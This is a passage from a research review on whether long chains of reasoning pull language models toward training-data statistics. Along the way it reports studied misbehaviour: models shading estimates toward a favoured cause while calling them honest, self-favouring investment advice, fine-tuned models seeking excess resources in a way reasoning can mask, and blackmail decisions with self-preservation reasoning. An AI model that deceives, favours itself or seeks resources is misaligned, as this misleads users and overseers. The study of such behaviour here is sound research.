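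Gu and colleagues' results on random digits may show post-training strengthening answers that a model already favoured. They measured the probability models gave each digit from 0 to 9 when answering without thinking, before and after post-training. In Qwen3-8B, the highest probability for any digit rose from about 14% to 66%. The pretrained version of OLMo 3 7B gave the digit 3 a probability of 13%, slightly less than it gave 4, while the reasoning version gave 3 a probability of 69% and 4 only 4%. This matches Ansari's results on random numbers. But post-training didn't simply strengthen OLMo's favourite, since 3 started behind 4. The comparison also covers all of post-training, so it doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

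### New proofs as counterevidence

The proofs AI models found in the autumn of 2026 show that models can reach results that are not in any training text. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In early December, Anthropic posted a paper by its model Claude that used a counterexample to settle the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, describes the counterexample.

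Most mathematicians believed that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes at least about n log n steps, as David Harvey explained in an October note on OpenAI's new algorithm. The algorithm needs slightly fewer. If a model's conclusions always returned to the most common view in its training text, the model should have concluded that no such algorithm exists.

These results rule out the strongest form of the worry, that long reasoning can only reproduce what the corpus already contains. They are consistent with Prystawski and colleagues' theory, because a new proof can combine familiar steps in a way nobody has before.

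Proofs found by models are weak evidence about how strong the pull is in an ordinary chain of thought, because people or programs can check proofs and discard the attempts that fail. Suppose a strong pull toward standard methods leaves a model with a one in a thousand chance of finding the right argument. In 5,000 independent attempts, it would still have a more than 99% chance of finding the argument at least once. Someone who asks one question and reads one answer doesn't benefit from repeated attempts and checking. The failed attempts would be better evidence about the pull, because they would show whether the models kept returning to the methods used most in earlier papers.

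## Do judgement biases and trained dispositions fade as reasoning gets longer?

People often ask models for estimates or choices that nobody can check mechanically, so a bias can easily go unnoticed. Psychologists attribute many human biases to fast, intuitive judgement, which slower deliberation can override. If a chain of thought works like deliberation, a model's biases should shrink as it reasons for longer, but if the chain pulls the model toward habits it learned in training, those biases should persist or grow.

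### Six biases and a measured amount of reasoning

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models 30 management scenarios, five for each of six biases. Each scenario has two versions that differ only in a detail that shouldn't affect the decision. For anchoring, this is a number that people's estimates tend to move toward. The model answers by choosing an option on a scale with 7 or 11 points. If C is its average choice without the detail, T its average choice with it, and n the number of options, the bias score is

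s = k(T − C)/(n − 1).

Here k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score always means the model shifted in the same direction as people do. For example, if an anchor moves the average choice from 3 to 4.2 on a 7-point scale, the score is 0.2.

The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. Kraishan compared each reasoning model with a close relative that answered directly, or with the same model with reasoning switched off. The study used 12,350 calls, with reasoning limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. These limits were a poor guide to how much the models reasoned. Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 437 tokens at the 1,024 limit and 620 at the 8,192 limit. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every limit above zero. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the 1,024 limit, and their reasoning couldn't be switched off. Kraishan therefore measured the amount of reasoning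 by the number of tokens each model actually produced.

No model's bias fell reliably as it reasoned more. In absolute value, the reasoning models' bias scores were 0.031 higher than their counterparts', which is within the margin of error. Claude is the cleanest test because the same weights produced anywhere from no reasoning to several hundred tokens of it, and its bias stayed about the same. GPT-5.1 became slightly more biased, but it wrote about the same amount whenever it reasoned, so its result only compares some reasoning with none. The study provides no evidence about chains much longer than 3,400 tokens.

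The direction of the biases was more surprising.

| Bias | What people tend to do | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Move estimates toward an irrelevant number | 0.163 | 0.111 to 0.215 |
| Framing | Choose differently when the same outcomes appear as gains or as losses | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Loss aversion | Give losses more weight than equal gains | −0.586 | −0.914 to 0.031 |
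| Confirmation | Favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
| Escalation of commitment | Continue a failing plan because of what they have invested | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Availability | Judge events more likely when examples come to mind easily | −0.035 | −0.068 to 0.005 |

Anchoring was the only bias that ran in the human direction. Framing was reliably reversed, but the evidence for the other reversals is weaker because there were only five scenarios per bias. Kraishan notes that the scores for framing, loss aversion, confirmation and escalation were negative in all seven models. But all seven answered the same scenarios, so an oddity in the scenarios could have affected them all similarly. Reasoning moved the scores of Claude and GPT-5.1 slightly further from the human direction, whereas we would expect the opposite if reasoning made them imitate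 human judgement more closely.

Kraishan also tried telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This lowered the average score in all five anchoring scenarios, but only by 0.015, about a tenth of the bias, and the result was not quite statistically significant (p = .057). Kraishan contrasts this with longer reasoning, which had no detectable effect on anchoring. With five scenarios, though, an effect that small would be hard to detect in the test of reasoning length too.

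### Reasoning and the order of the options

The order of the options shouldn't affect a decision either. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked models to choose between two investment portfolios, given each one's expected return and risk. They showed each pair in both orders and estimated how much appearing first adds to the log-odds that a model picks an option. For four small models, they repeated this with an instruction to reason before choosing. The table converts their estimates into the probability that a model picks the first of two options it otherwise values equally.

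| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 93% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 59% | 82% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58% | 24% |

Reasoning strengthened the preference for the first option in Llama, Gemma and Ministral and reversed it in Qwen. Part of the increase arises because reasoning made the models more decisive, so they also responded more strongly to return and risk. But the effect of position also grew relative to the effect of returns, by a factor of about three in Llama and Gemma and 1.6 in Ministral. Qwen's reversal is weaker evidence, because its preference also changed sign without reasoning when Buchanan and Foster used a random sample of portfolio pairs. They don't give margins of error for the estimates with reasoning. They suggest that a chain of thought may rationalise a position bias instead of correcting it.

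Position mattered only when the options were hard to tell apart. In tests without reasoning, it never decided the choice when one portfolio had a higher return and lower risk. When the two were about equally good, models chose the same position in both orders 42% of the time. The preferences for certain random numbers also had the most influence when nothing in the question determined the answer.

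### Stereotypes with reasoning on and off

Social stereotypes are more likely than position biases to come from pretraining text, since people write them down. Researchers often test for stereotypes with the BBQ question set. As *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (2025) explains, some BBQ questions don't include enough information for an answer. If a model is asked who most likely committed a crime and has no clues, it shouldn't favour anyone. Other questions include the relevant facts, and the model should follow them even when they contradict a stereotype.

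*Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?* (2025) reports that reasoning models answered the bias benchmark BBQ more accurately but in many cases amplified stereotypes, especially when the question lacked information. Reasoning models usually also differ from other models in their training, so comparing the same model with reasoning on and off is more informative.

Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, made such a comparison in five model families, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. They removed the "unknown" option from BBQ so that the models had to choose between two social groups, and added a short cue favouring one group or the other, such as a statement of the user's preference. On average, a cue changed how often a model chose a group by 17.7 percentage points.

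Reasoning weakened the effect of the user's preferences and emotional appeals, but greatly strengthened the effect of three worked examples that all favoured the same group. The examples could be chosen to favour either group, so reasoning was strengthening a pull toward the prompt, not toward a stereotype from training. On questions about who has some negative quality, the models chose the poorer person 68% of the time without any cue. Cues moved the models away from this stereotype more easily than they strengthened it, so the stereotype did not behave like a strong attractor.

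Once a stereotype is in a chain of reasoning, it can still bias the conclusion. In *Self-Debias*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced models to begin their reasoning with a stereotyped sentence, for example that chief executives need to be dominant and so the male candidate is the better choice. This lowered accuracy in every model, in one case by 11.6 points. In 12–33% of chains, the model then wrote a word such as "Wait" or "But", as if to correct itself, but usually reached the biased conclusion anyway. In Zhou and colleagues' mathematics experiment, models nearly always recovered from a false sentence, but that sentence came after their own correct work.

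Forcing the first sentence shows what happens after a stereotype appears, but it doesn't measure how often models introduce one themselves. When Feng and colleagues let Qwen3-8B reason freely about 1,000 BBQ questions, it got 89 wrong, and only about 26 of those wrong answers relied on stereotyped reasoning.

When four models reviewed and revised their answers, their average scores across eight tests, six of them about fairness, fell by 6.5 to 13.5 points. Lower scores don't necessarily mean more stereotyping, since in a related test the models often refused to answer or wrote incoherent revisions. After Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a model on about 20,000 annotated examples, including corrections of biased reasoning, the same kind of review raised its scores by up to half a point. So whether review helps seems to depend on post-training as well as on how much the model reasons.

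### Estimates that serve a good cause

Models can also bias an answer toward an outcome they favour. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to make nine rough estimates, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. After finding each model's median answer, the researchers asked again, adding that the user had made a bet with a friend and would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above that median, and to a bad cause if it wasn't. Another version swapped the two causes.

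The donation has no bearing on how many spots giraffes have, so a model that ignores it should land on the good side half the time. If p is the share of answers on the good side across both versions, then

bias = 2(p − 0.5).

Averaging the two versions cancels out any tendency to move toward the threshold itself. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, which means about 90% of their estimates fell on the good side. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16.

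Betley and colleagues divided each model's reasoning chains into five groups by length. Longer chains had less bias in most models, but not in the Qwen models or Gemini 2.5. Betley and colleagues caution against concluding that reasoning reduces bias, because models tend to keep reasoning when their first estimate falls on the bad side and to stop sooner when it falls on the good side.

An invented example shows how misleading the correlation can be. Suppose a model's first estimates split evenly between the good side and the bad side. The model stops if its first estimate is on the good side. Otherwise it keeps reasoning, and half the time it ends up on the good side. All the short chains then end on the good side, for a bias of 1, while the long chains split evenly, for a bias of 0. Yet the extra reasoning alone raised the overall bias from 0 to 0.5.

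The chains contain similar revisions. In one, an answer below 40 million would benefit the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly describing its estimates as honest in its reasoning. Averaged over the nine questions, Claude Opus 4.7's estimates rose during the chain when a higher number served the good cause and fell when a lower one did. In these cases, continued reasoning moved the answer toward the model's preference.

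Betley and colleagues also found less bias in Claude models at higher reasoning levels. This is better evidence that reasoning can help, because the experimenter sets the level in advance, so a bad first estimate can't affect it. But even at its maximum level, Opus 4.7 shifted its estimates of giraffe spots toward the good cause. More reasoning might improve the first estimates while later revisions still push them toward the good cause, but the overall scores don't separate these effects.

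### How reasoning can mask a fine-tuned disposition

The models already had all these biases before they were studied. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (October 2026), Kaplan instead trained a new tendency into a model and measured how much of it remained after reasoning. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions with answers but no reasoning, and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. Earlier research had shown that training on harmful answers like these can make models behave badly in unrelated situations.

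One test used 180 prompts to measure self-interest. The prompts asked, for example, whether the model would accept more resources or access than its task needed, and only declining counted as aligned. Kaplan compared each model with one fine-tuned only on correct answers, to separate the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning in general. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of aligned answers and how often the model gave harmful answers to new medical questions.

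| Harmful share of training examples | Change in aligned answers: reasoning off | Reasoning on | Harmful medical answers: reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −4.7 | 0.0 | 8% | 0% |
| 50% | −15.0 | −0.9 | 25% | 0% |
| 75% | −30.4 | −1.2 | 42% | 2% |
| 90% | −36.1 | −8.7 | 51% | 4% |
| 100% | −42.9 | −12.1 | 54% | 7% |

With reasoning on, the change in self-interest was undetectable when up to 75% of the training data was harmful, and appeared at 90%. With reasoning off, the model behaved worse at each step, using the same weights. Measurements of its internal activations also rose steadily, so training had changed the model well before the change appeared in its answers with reasoning on.

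A small amount of reasoning removed much of the drop in aligned answers. In a separate experiment, Kaplan stopped the reasoning after a fixed number of tokens and made the model answer. At 75% harmful data, the drop was 20.9 points with no reasoning and 4.7 points with 256 tokens, even though most of the 256-token chains were unfinished. Longer reasoning added little, with drops of 1.7 points at 1,024 tokens and 4.4 at 4,096. At 100% harmful data, 256 tokens removed about half of the drop, and going beyond 1,024 gave no further improvement. If the pull built up gradually over a long chain, the drop would have kept shrinking as the reasoning got longer.

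Some of the improvement could be a ceiling effect, because reasoning makes even the model trained on correct answers more aligned, leaving less room for differences at the top of the scale. Kaplan argues that a ceiling can't explain a change of 30 points, and a rough calculation supports this. If the 75% model lost the same amount in log-odds with reasoning as it did without, its share of aligned answers would fall by about 12 points, but the measured fall was only 1.2. At 100%, the same calculation predicts a fall of about 20 points, compared with the measured 12, so the ceiling may explain more of the difference there.

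The model's aligned answers also don't seem to conceal misaligned reasoning. A classifier found that combination in fewer than 2% of replies. But in the main experiment, Kaplan discarded chains that ran out of tokens and asked the question again. Because the longest chains may have been somewhat less aligned, this could have made reasoning look more protective than it is. Results also differed by up to three points between servers, and the experiment covers only one small reasoning model.

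### What reasoning might be restoring

Kaplan suggests two ways in which reasoning could return the model to its earlier behaviour. First, because the harmful examples went straight from question to answer, they may have mainly changed the model's direct answers. Its behaviour after reasoning would still depend largely on how the developer had trained it to reason. Second, the content of the reasoning could give the model's original safety training a chance to override the new tendency.

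To separate these explanations, Kaplan replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of filler, either a row of dots or one sentence repeated over and over. An earlier version had used text about a trip to Kyoto, but the model then started answering questions about the trip. At 75% harmful data, the drop in aligned answers was as follows:

| Text before the answer | Drop in aligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 22.9 points |
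| Dots | 14.9 points |
| Repeated sentence | 14.7 points |
| The model's own reasoning | 4.7 points |

The difference between filler and no reasoning was statistically significant in only one of four comparisons. If filler does help, then merely having a reasoning phase changes how the model answers, as the first explanation predicts. The evidence is stronger that the model's own reasoning works better than filler, which supports the second explanation, though both explanations could be partly right.

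### Which layer of training do these results point to?

In Kaplan's experiment, reasoning seems to restore behaviour from earlier post-training after newer post-training has changed the direct answers. The most likely source of Qwen's habit of declining unnecessary resources is its developer's post-training, since developers train for this kind of behaviour. Pretraining could also contribute, and Kaplan didn't test the pretrained version. But these results aren't evidence that reasoning moved the answers toward the most common patterns in web text. They also show that a return to earlier training can be an improvement.

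The preferences reported in *Value Leakage* also seem to come mainly from post-training. In another of Betley and colleagues' tests, a user considering an investment asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude models gave a lower probability for an investment in Anthropic than for one in another company. GPT models showed no preference for OpenAI, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. If these preferences came from web text, models from different developers should tend to favour the same company. A preference for good causes is harder to trace, because both pretraining and post-training could encourage it.

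The source of the six judgement biases is less clear. Kraishan suggests that the reversals come from training models to give answers people regard as rational. For example, a model that always chose the highest expected value would score as reversed on loss aversion. Kraishan also cites earlier research in which instruction tuning introduced biases that the pretrained model lacked. Anchoring could come from human writing or from a tendency to reuse numbers in the prompt. Without the pretrained versions of these models, we can't tell.

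Position bias doesn't seem to come from word frequency, because Buchanan and Foster found no meaningful difference when they replaced the labels A and B with random ones. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the bias in Llama 3.1 8B, so post-training can override it whatever its origin. Feng and colleagues attribute stereotypes to the pretraining data, which is plausible, but they didn't compare the models' errors with how often each stereotype appears in that data. Most of these studies didn't compare errors with training-data frequency, and neither did much of the work on frequent answers.

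Kaplan proposes testing the mismatch explanation directly by fine-tuning a model on the same harmful answers with reasoning included. If reasoning no longer protected the model, the earlier protection would have depended on what fine-tuning on answers alone had left unchanged. If reasoning still protected the model, the content of the reasoning would be the better explanation.

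## How could drift toward training-data statistics be measured?

Most studies so far have not measured both the training statistics and the model's belief as it reasons. Open models make this possible because anyone can run them, stop them partway through a chain of reasoning and, in a few cases, search their training text.

### Choosing a reference distribution

Corpus counts are the most direct reference distribution. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts country names in the pretraining text of OLMo-2, a family of open models, treating variants such as "U.S.A." and "United States" as the same name. China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million times. Outsiders can't do this for Claude or GPT, so a test based on counts has to leave out the strongest models.

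It can also be hard to tell whether a model is relying on corpus counts or knows the right answer. Countries that the corpus mentions more often tend to be larger (the correlation is 0.62 on logarithmic scales), so a model that correctly picks the larger of two countries will often pick the more frequent one too. Chan and colleagues therefore also asked for the smaller value, where the more frequent option is usually wrong. They tested the largest OLMo-2 model early in its pretraining on nine kinds of comparison, such as area and birth year. In eight of the nine, frequency predicted the model's choices better than the true values or the order of the options did.

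The choice of what to count also matters. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.82 between how OLMo models represent facts internally and how often the two parts of a fact occur together in the training data. The correlations were lower, at 0.66 and 0.59, for how often each part occurs.

The probabilities of a pretrained model avoid this problem because they already depend on the context. But a good pretrained model also gives high probability to correct answers, so movement toward its distribution may just be progress toward the correct answer. A researcher can reduce this ambiguity by removing the decisive information from the question before measuring the pretrained model's answer probabilities.

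The direct-answer distribution is the easiest to obtain, since it requires only switching reasoning off. It reflects pretraining, post-training and the evidence in the question, so a return to it wouldn't show which of them is responsible. Comparing answers only with this distribution can also miss a return to other learned behavior. In Kaplan's experiment, reasoning moved a model away from its direct answers and toward habits that probably came from earlier post-training.

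This reference has another problem. In Datta and colleagues' method, a chain's path starts at the answer the model gives before any reasoning, so the chain can't return to the direct-answer distribution unless something first moves it away.

### Starting from different answers

The researcher therefore needs chains that start from widely separated answers to the same question. The simplest way is to write an opening such as "The answer is probably B", but a model may disregard it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences into the reasoning of models that were deciding whether to blackmail someone. Handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns had little effect on the decision, while sentences with similar meanings had a larger effect when the model had generated them at that point. So if a model quickly abandons a handwritten opening, it may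 be reacting to text it would never have written, in which case the starting answer will seem to lose its influence more easily than it really does.

Another of their experiments suggests a better way. They gave a small version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, for example that a professor thinks the answer is B. They then copied the first part of the model's reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue 100 times. The more of the reasoning they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. Researchers could therefore use different hints on the same question to get openings that the model wrote itself but that favor different answers.

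The next step is to measure how far each chain is from the reference. If P gives the model's current probability for each answer a, and Q gives the reference probability, the total variation distance is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|.

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. When there are only two possible answers, it is simply the difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to one of them. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

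D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) log(P(a)/Q(a)).

KL divergence grows quickly when the model favours an answer that the reference makes very unlikely, and becomes infinite if the reference gives that answer a probability of zero. Corpus counts often contain zeros, so a researcher using KL divergence has to add a small amount to every count. Total variation doesn't need this correction.

As an invented example, take a question with two possible answers, of which the reference gives answer A a probability of 0.7. Let b be the model's belief in A. If each round covers 30% of the distance to the reference, the next belief is

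b + 0.3(0.7 − b).

Starting beliefs of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 then become 0.28, 0.56 and 0.84 after one round, and 0.60, 0.67 and 0.73 after five. The table compares the first round with three other processes. In the lock-in column, each belief's distance from 0.5 grows by a fifth. In the last two columns, the model is working out the right answer, and each round moves its belief 30% of the way to certainty.

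| Starting belief in A | Pull toward the reference | Lock-in | Reasoning when A is correct | Reasoning when A is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

Lock-in is easy to recognise because it spreads the beliefs apart. The other three processes all reduce the gap between the highest and lowest belief from 0.8 to 0.56, so the starting points lose influence equally fast in each.

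Distance from the reference can also be misleading. The average distance starts at 0.33. A pull toward the reference reduces it to 0.23, but when A is correct, sound reasoning also reduces it, to 0.20. Only the chain that starts at 0.9 distinguishes the two, because it falls under a pull toward the reference and rises under sound reasoning. Questions on which the frequent answer is wrong are more informative. If A is wrong, the chain that starts at 0.5 rises under a pull toward the reference and falls under sound reasoning.

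The reference and the correct answer may both pull on the model's belief. Suppose the reference belief in A is 0.7, the correct belief is 0, and each round covers 10% of the distance to the reference and 20% of the distance to the correct answer. Together, these are equivalent to a single pull that covers 30% of the distance to 0.23 each round. If a second question is just as hard but has a reference of 0.4, its chains settle at 0.13. The endpoint has moved by a third of the change in the reference, so a third of the total pull comes from the reference. This comparison requires many questions that differ in their reference distributions but are otherwise similar.

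### Noise that looks like a pull

Random errors in the first reading of a belief can create a pull where none exists, which is why Akke and colleagues corrected for them. If the true beliefs never change, the slope of the apparent change against the first reading is

−(variance of the errors) / (variance of the beliefs + variance of the errors).

For example, if the true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the slope is −0.01/0.05, or −0.2. A model that moved a fifth of the way to the average belief in each round would produce the same slope.

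Researchers can remove this false pull by taking two separate readings at the start, using one to sort or select the chains and the other to calculate how far they move. This works because the errors in the two readings are independent. In this example, a real pull of 0.3 would still appear, but as 0.24, because the reading used for sorting is noisy. Researchers can calculate this weakening (a factor of 0.8) from the two starting readings and correct for it.

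*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a procedure that suits this purpose, because it samples several short completions each time it cuts off a chain of reasoning. Twenty completions, split into two groups of ten, can provide two separate readings of the model's belief. But if the true belief is 0.5, a reading from ten completions has a typical error of 0.16, and reducing that to 0.05 takes 100 completions per reading.

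On multiple-choice questions, the researcher can read the probabilities of the options directly, which removes sampling error. But the wording of the request and the letters attached to the options can still affect the result, so the two readings should use different wordings and option orders.

### Comparing short and long reasoning

Models write more when a question is hard for them, so comparing long chains with short ones can also mean comparing hard questions with easier ones. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) found a correlation of −0.25 between length and correctness in ordinary samples from Qwen3-4B. The correlation fell to about zero when they paired chains from the same model that answered the same question and followed the same plan, with one chain at least 1.5 times as long as the other. Pooled over 13 independently trained reasoning models,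 the longer chains were only half a percentage point less accurate on mathematics problems than the shorter ones.

Pairing only chains with the same plan would be a mistake in a test for drift, because it would remove the effect the researcher is looking for. On altered puzzles, models seem to return to familiar methods more than to familiar answers, and switching to a familiar method would change the plan.

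Resampling from a fixed prefix avoids this. The researcher takes one opening, has the model continue it many times, and measures the model's belief at the same token counts in every continuation. If a chain finishes early, its final answer still counts in the later averages, which avoids the selection effect found in studies of overthinking.

Asking a model for more reasoning does not reliably produce it. According to *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens on school mathematics problems when prompted to use 256, and 735 when prompted to use 1,024. Quadrupling the request raised token use by only 70%. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that changing the effort setting barely changed length on arithmetic.

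Recording the tokens each model actually used, as Kraishan did, is necessary but not sufficient, because that number depends on the question's difficulty. Cutting chains off at preselected lengths makes length known and independent of difficulty, but it can stop the reasoning mid-step. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) therefore adds eight uncut chains per question, sorted by length. It also points out that turning thinking off or changing an effort setting can change the prompt as well as the amount of reasoning, so a difference between two settings may have nothing to do with length.

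### Reading a belief without changing it

Cutting off a chain of reasoning and prompting the model for an answer puts it in a situation it rarely encounters, so the answer may differ from the one it favored just before the cutoff. The answer may also benefit from a little extra computation, since the model processes several more tokens before giving it.

Cutting a copy of the chain leaves the original undisturbed, but the request for an answer could still change the answer. Researchers can check for this by comparing several wordings of the request and by using a method that adds no text, such as a probe. If the forced answers and the probe show the same movement, the request probably didn't cause it. If they differ, the movement may come from the measurement.

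Kaplan's control, which replaces the reasoning with filler tokens, can also test one proposed mechanism for drift, that the question loses influence as the text after it grows. If the model's beliefs moved toward the reference as much after filler as after reasoning, the amount of text would be the likelier cause. If they moved only after reasoning, the likelier cause would be the content of the reasoning.

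Filler can itself affect accuracy, however. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) cites an experiment in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that require three linked facts. Models can apparently use the extra positions for computation. But in Wang and Reid's experiments with rewritten chains, filler of the same length gave none of the benefit of more detailed reasoning. A careful test would include several kinds of filler and a condition with no added text.

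### Following chains in more detail

An average belief shows where chains go but not the steps they take to get there. To see those steps, researchers could sample hundreds of chains for the same question, group the sentences that mean the same thing, and draw each chain as a path from group to group. If chains start from different answers but later share the same steps, their paths will merge. If the shared steps belong to the usual solution of a familiar problem, that would suggest the chains are returning to a common method.

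So far, such graphs have been modestly informative. On a few puzzles, they were about as good as a strong language model that had seen 20 sample chains at predicting how often a partly written chain would end correctly. Neither did very well compared with always guessing 50%.

Repeated sampling gives firmer evidence about the effect of particular sentences. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview a job applicant and generated 500 reasoning chains for each version of a résumé. They grouped the sentences in each résumé's chains into 32 clusters and measured how the probability of an interview changed after each kind of sentence. Calling the applicant overqualified, for example, made rejection more likely.

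They also measured how persistently an idea comes back by removing a sentence, letting the model continue, and repeating this whenever the same content reappeared. In the blackmail scenario, statements about self-preservation stopped reappearing after one to four removals, and removing them hardly affected the decision. Planning statements were harder to eliminate and affected the decision more. The same procedure could test whether steps that are common in training text take more removals to eliminate than rare ones, although this study did not compare them.

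Probes can track a model's belief token by token. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from part of a chain of thought. Simple probes that read a single token did little better than chance, but probes that combined information from many tokens worked well. These could predict the answer almost from the start on questions that mostly test recall, while on difficult science questions their accuracy rose gradually as the model reasoned.

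A probe trained on a model's final answers estimates what Zhou and colleagues call the verdict, which can't reveal drift. Training it instead on the answers the model gives when stopped at each point in its reasoning is a better way to measure the commitment.

A probe can also pick up the word the model is about to write. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* describes a test on synthetic problems in which Qwen3.5-4B often named a wrong candidate before reaching the right answer. Just before it did so, a probe could identify the upcoming candidate with 97% accuracy, while a probe trained on the final answer was right only 22% of the time, close to chance. With Qwen3-8B on general knowledge questions, the final answer was easier to predict than the next candidate, so the problem isn't universal. Training a second probe on the next candidate would show which signal the first probe is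 detecting.

Other researchers model how activations change during reasoning. Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, recorded the last layer's activations after each sentence in about 9,800 chains from eight models. They reduced these to 40 dimensions, which kept about half of the variation, and described each step as a predictable drift plus random noise. A single rule for the drift explained 51% of the variation in the next state, and a version that switches among four patterns of drift explained 68%. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) uses a similar description of switching states.

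These results show that activations move in partly predictable ways from sentence to sentence. They don't show that the answers drift, because Carson and Reisizadeh fitted their model to the reasoning process, not the final answer. A model could settle into a stable pattern, such as checking its work, while the answer it favors is still changing. Activations could help measure drift if a researcher could translate each state into an answer and then check how the answers move relative to a reference distribution.

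*Lines of Thought in Large Language Models* (Sarfati, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has a similar title, but it models how activations change from layer to layer while a network processes a single token. It does not cover reasoning over many steps.

### Changing the training data

Even a well-controlled test on existing models only shows a correlation with frequency, because common answers differ from rare ones in many other ways. To establish a cause, a researcher has to train models on corpora that differ only in how common one answer is.

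Suppose a corpus describes two invented rivers, the Orrin and the Tesk. Every question lists the lengths of their sections, and the model must work out which river is longer. In passages unrelated to length, the researcher swaps the two names so that the Orrin receives 50%, 75% or 95% of the mentions, while the total number of mentions stays the same. All the models also learn from the same worked solutions, in which each river is the correct answer equally often.

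The researcher then asks questions to which the Tesk is the correct answer. Suppose that without reasoning, the models that read most about the Orrin choose it 20 percentage points more often than the models with an even corpus. If this difference shrinks to 5 points during reasoning, reasoning is weakening the influence of frequency, and if it grows to 35, reasoning is strengthening it. The test is more informative if the chains begin with openings that give every model the same initial belief, because any difference that appears later must then arise during the reasoning.

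Chan and colleagues came close to this. They trained models with 163 million parameters from scratch on natural text mixed with a small share of examples comparing countries or people. In some versions, the names' frequencies were as uneven as in ordinary text, and in others they were roughly equal. When the natural text was uneven, the models went through an early phase of choosing whichever name they had seen more often. This bias shrank with further training, but by the end the models were still more accurate when the correct answer was the more frequent name. The early phase nearly disappeared when the names were about equally frequent in all the training text.

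This is good evidence that frequency in the training data influences direct answers. However, evening out the natural text meant selecting different passages, which may have changed the subjects the models read about. Chan and colleagues also read each choice directly from the model's probabilities, without a chain of thought.

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, controlled the content more tightly by continuing the training of three existing models with about 3 billion parameters. They invented 50 pairs of people and wrote 40 training sentences about each person. At the lowest dose, two sentences linked a person to each of two institutions. At the highest dose, 28 sentences linked the person to one institution, while the other link still appeared in two. In the test question, both people's biographies mentioned the institution, so it gave no clue to the answer.

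The models still leaned toward the person that training had linked to it more often. The effect was close to zero with equal exposure and generally grew with the dose in all three models. At the highest dose, it was about nine times as large in Ministral 3 as in Llama 3.2. So frequency can change a preference even when the question and the correct answer stay the same. But Tong and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two names directly, again without having the models reason.

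The effect of frequency may also depend on which answer becomes more common. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on verbs that can appear in two constructions, as in "give the book to her" and "give her the book". Tripling the frequency of a verb's usual construction shifted the model's preference by 0.73 on the paper's scale, while tripling the unusual one shifted it by only 0.29 in the other direction. The river experiment should therefore make each name the common one in turn.

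None of these experiments includes a chain of thought. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes materials that could be used in one that does. A program generates the problems and controls the number of arithmetic steps separately from the story around them, and the evaluation checks every step as well as the answer. A researcher could keep the arithmetic fixed and vary only how often each name occurs in the stories. The same approach could make one solution method more common than another.

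Training a model that already reasons well on new text, as Tong and colleagues did, would take less compute than training one from scratch, but a negative result would be hard to interpret. The new training might change the model's direct answers but not how it reasons, as Kaplan suggested may happen with fine-tuning on answers alone. Training from scratch avoids this ambiguity because the model learns the frequencies from the same text as everything else.
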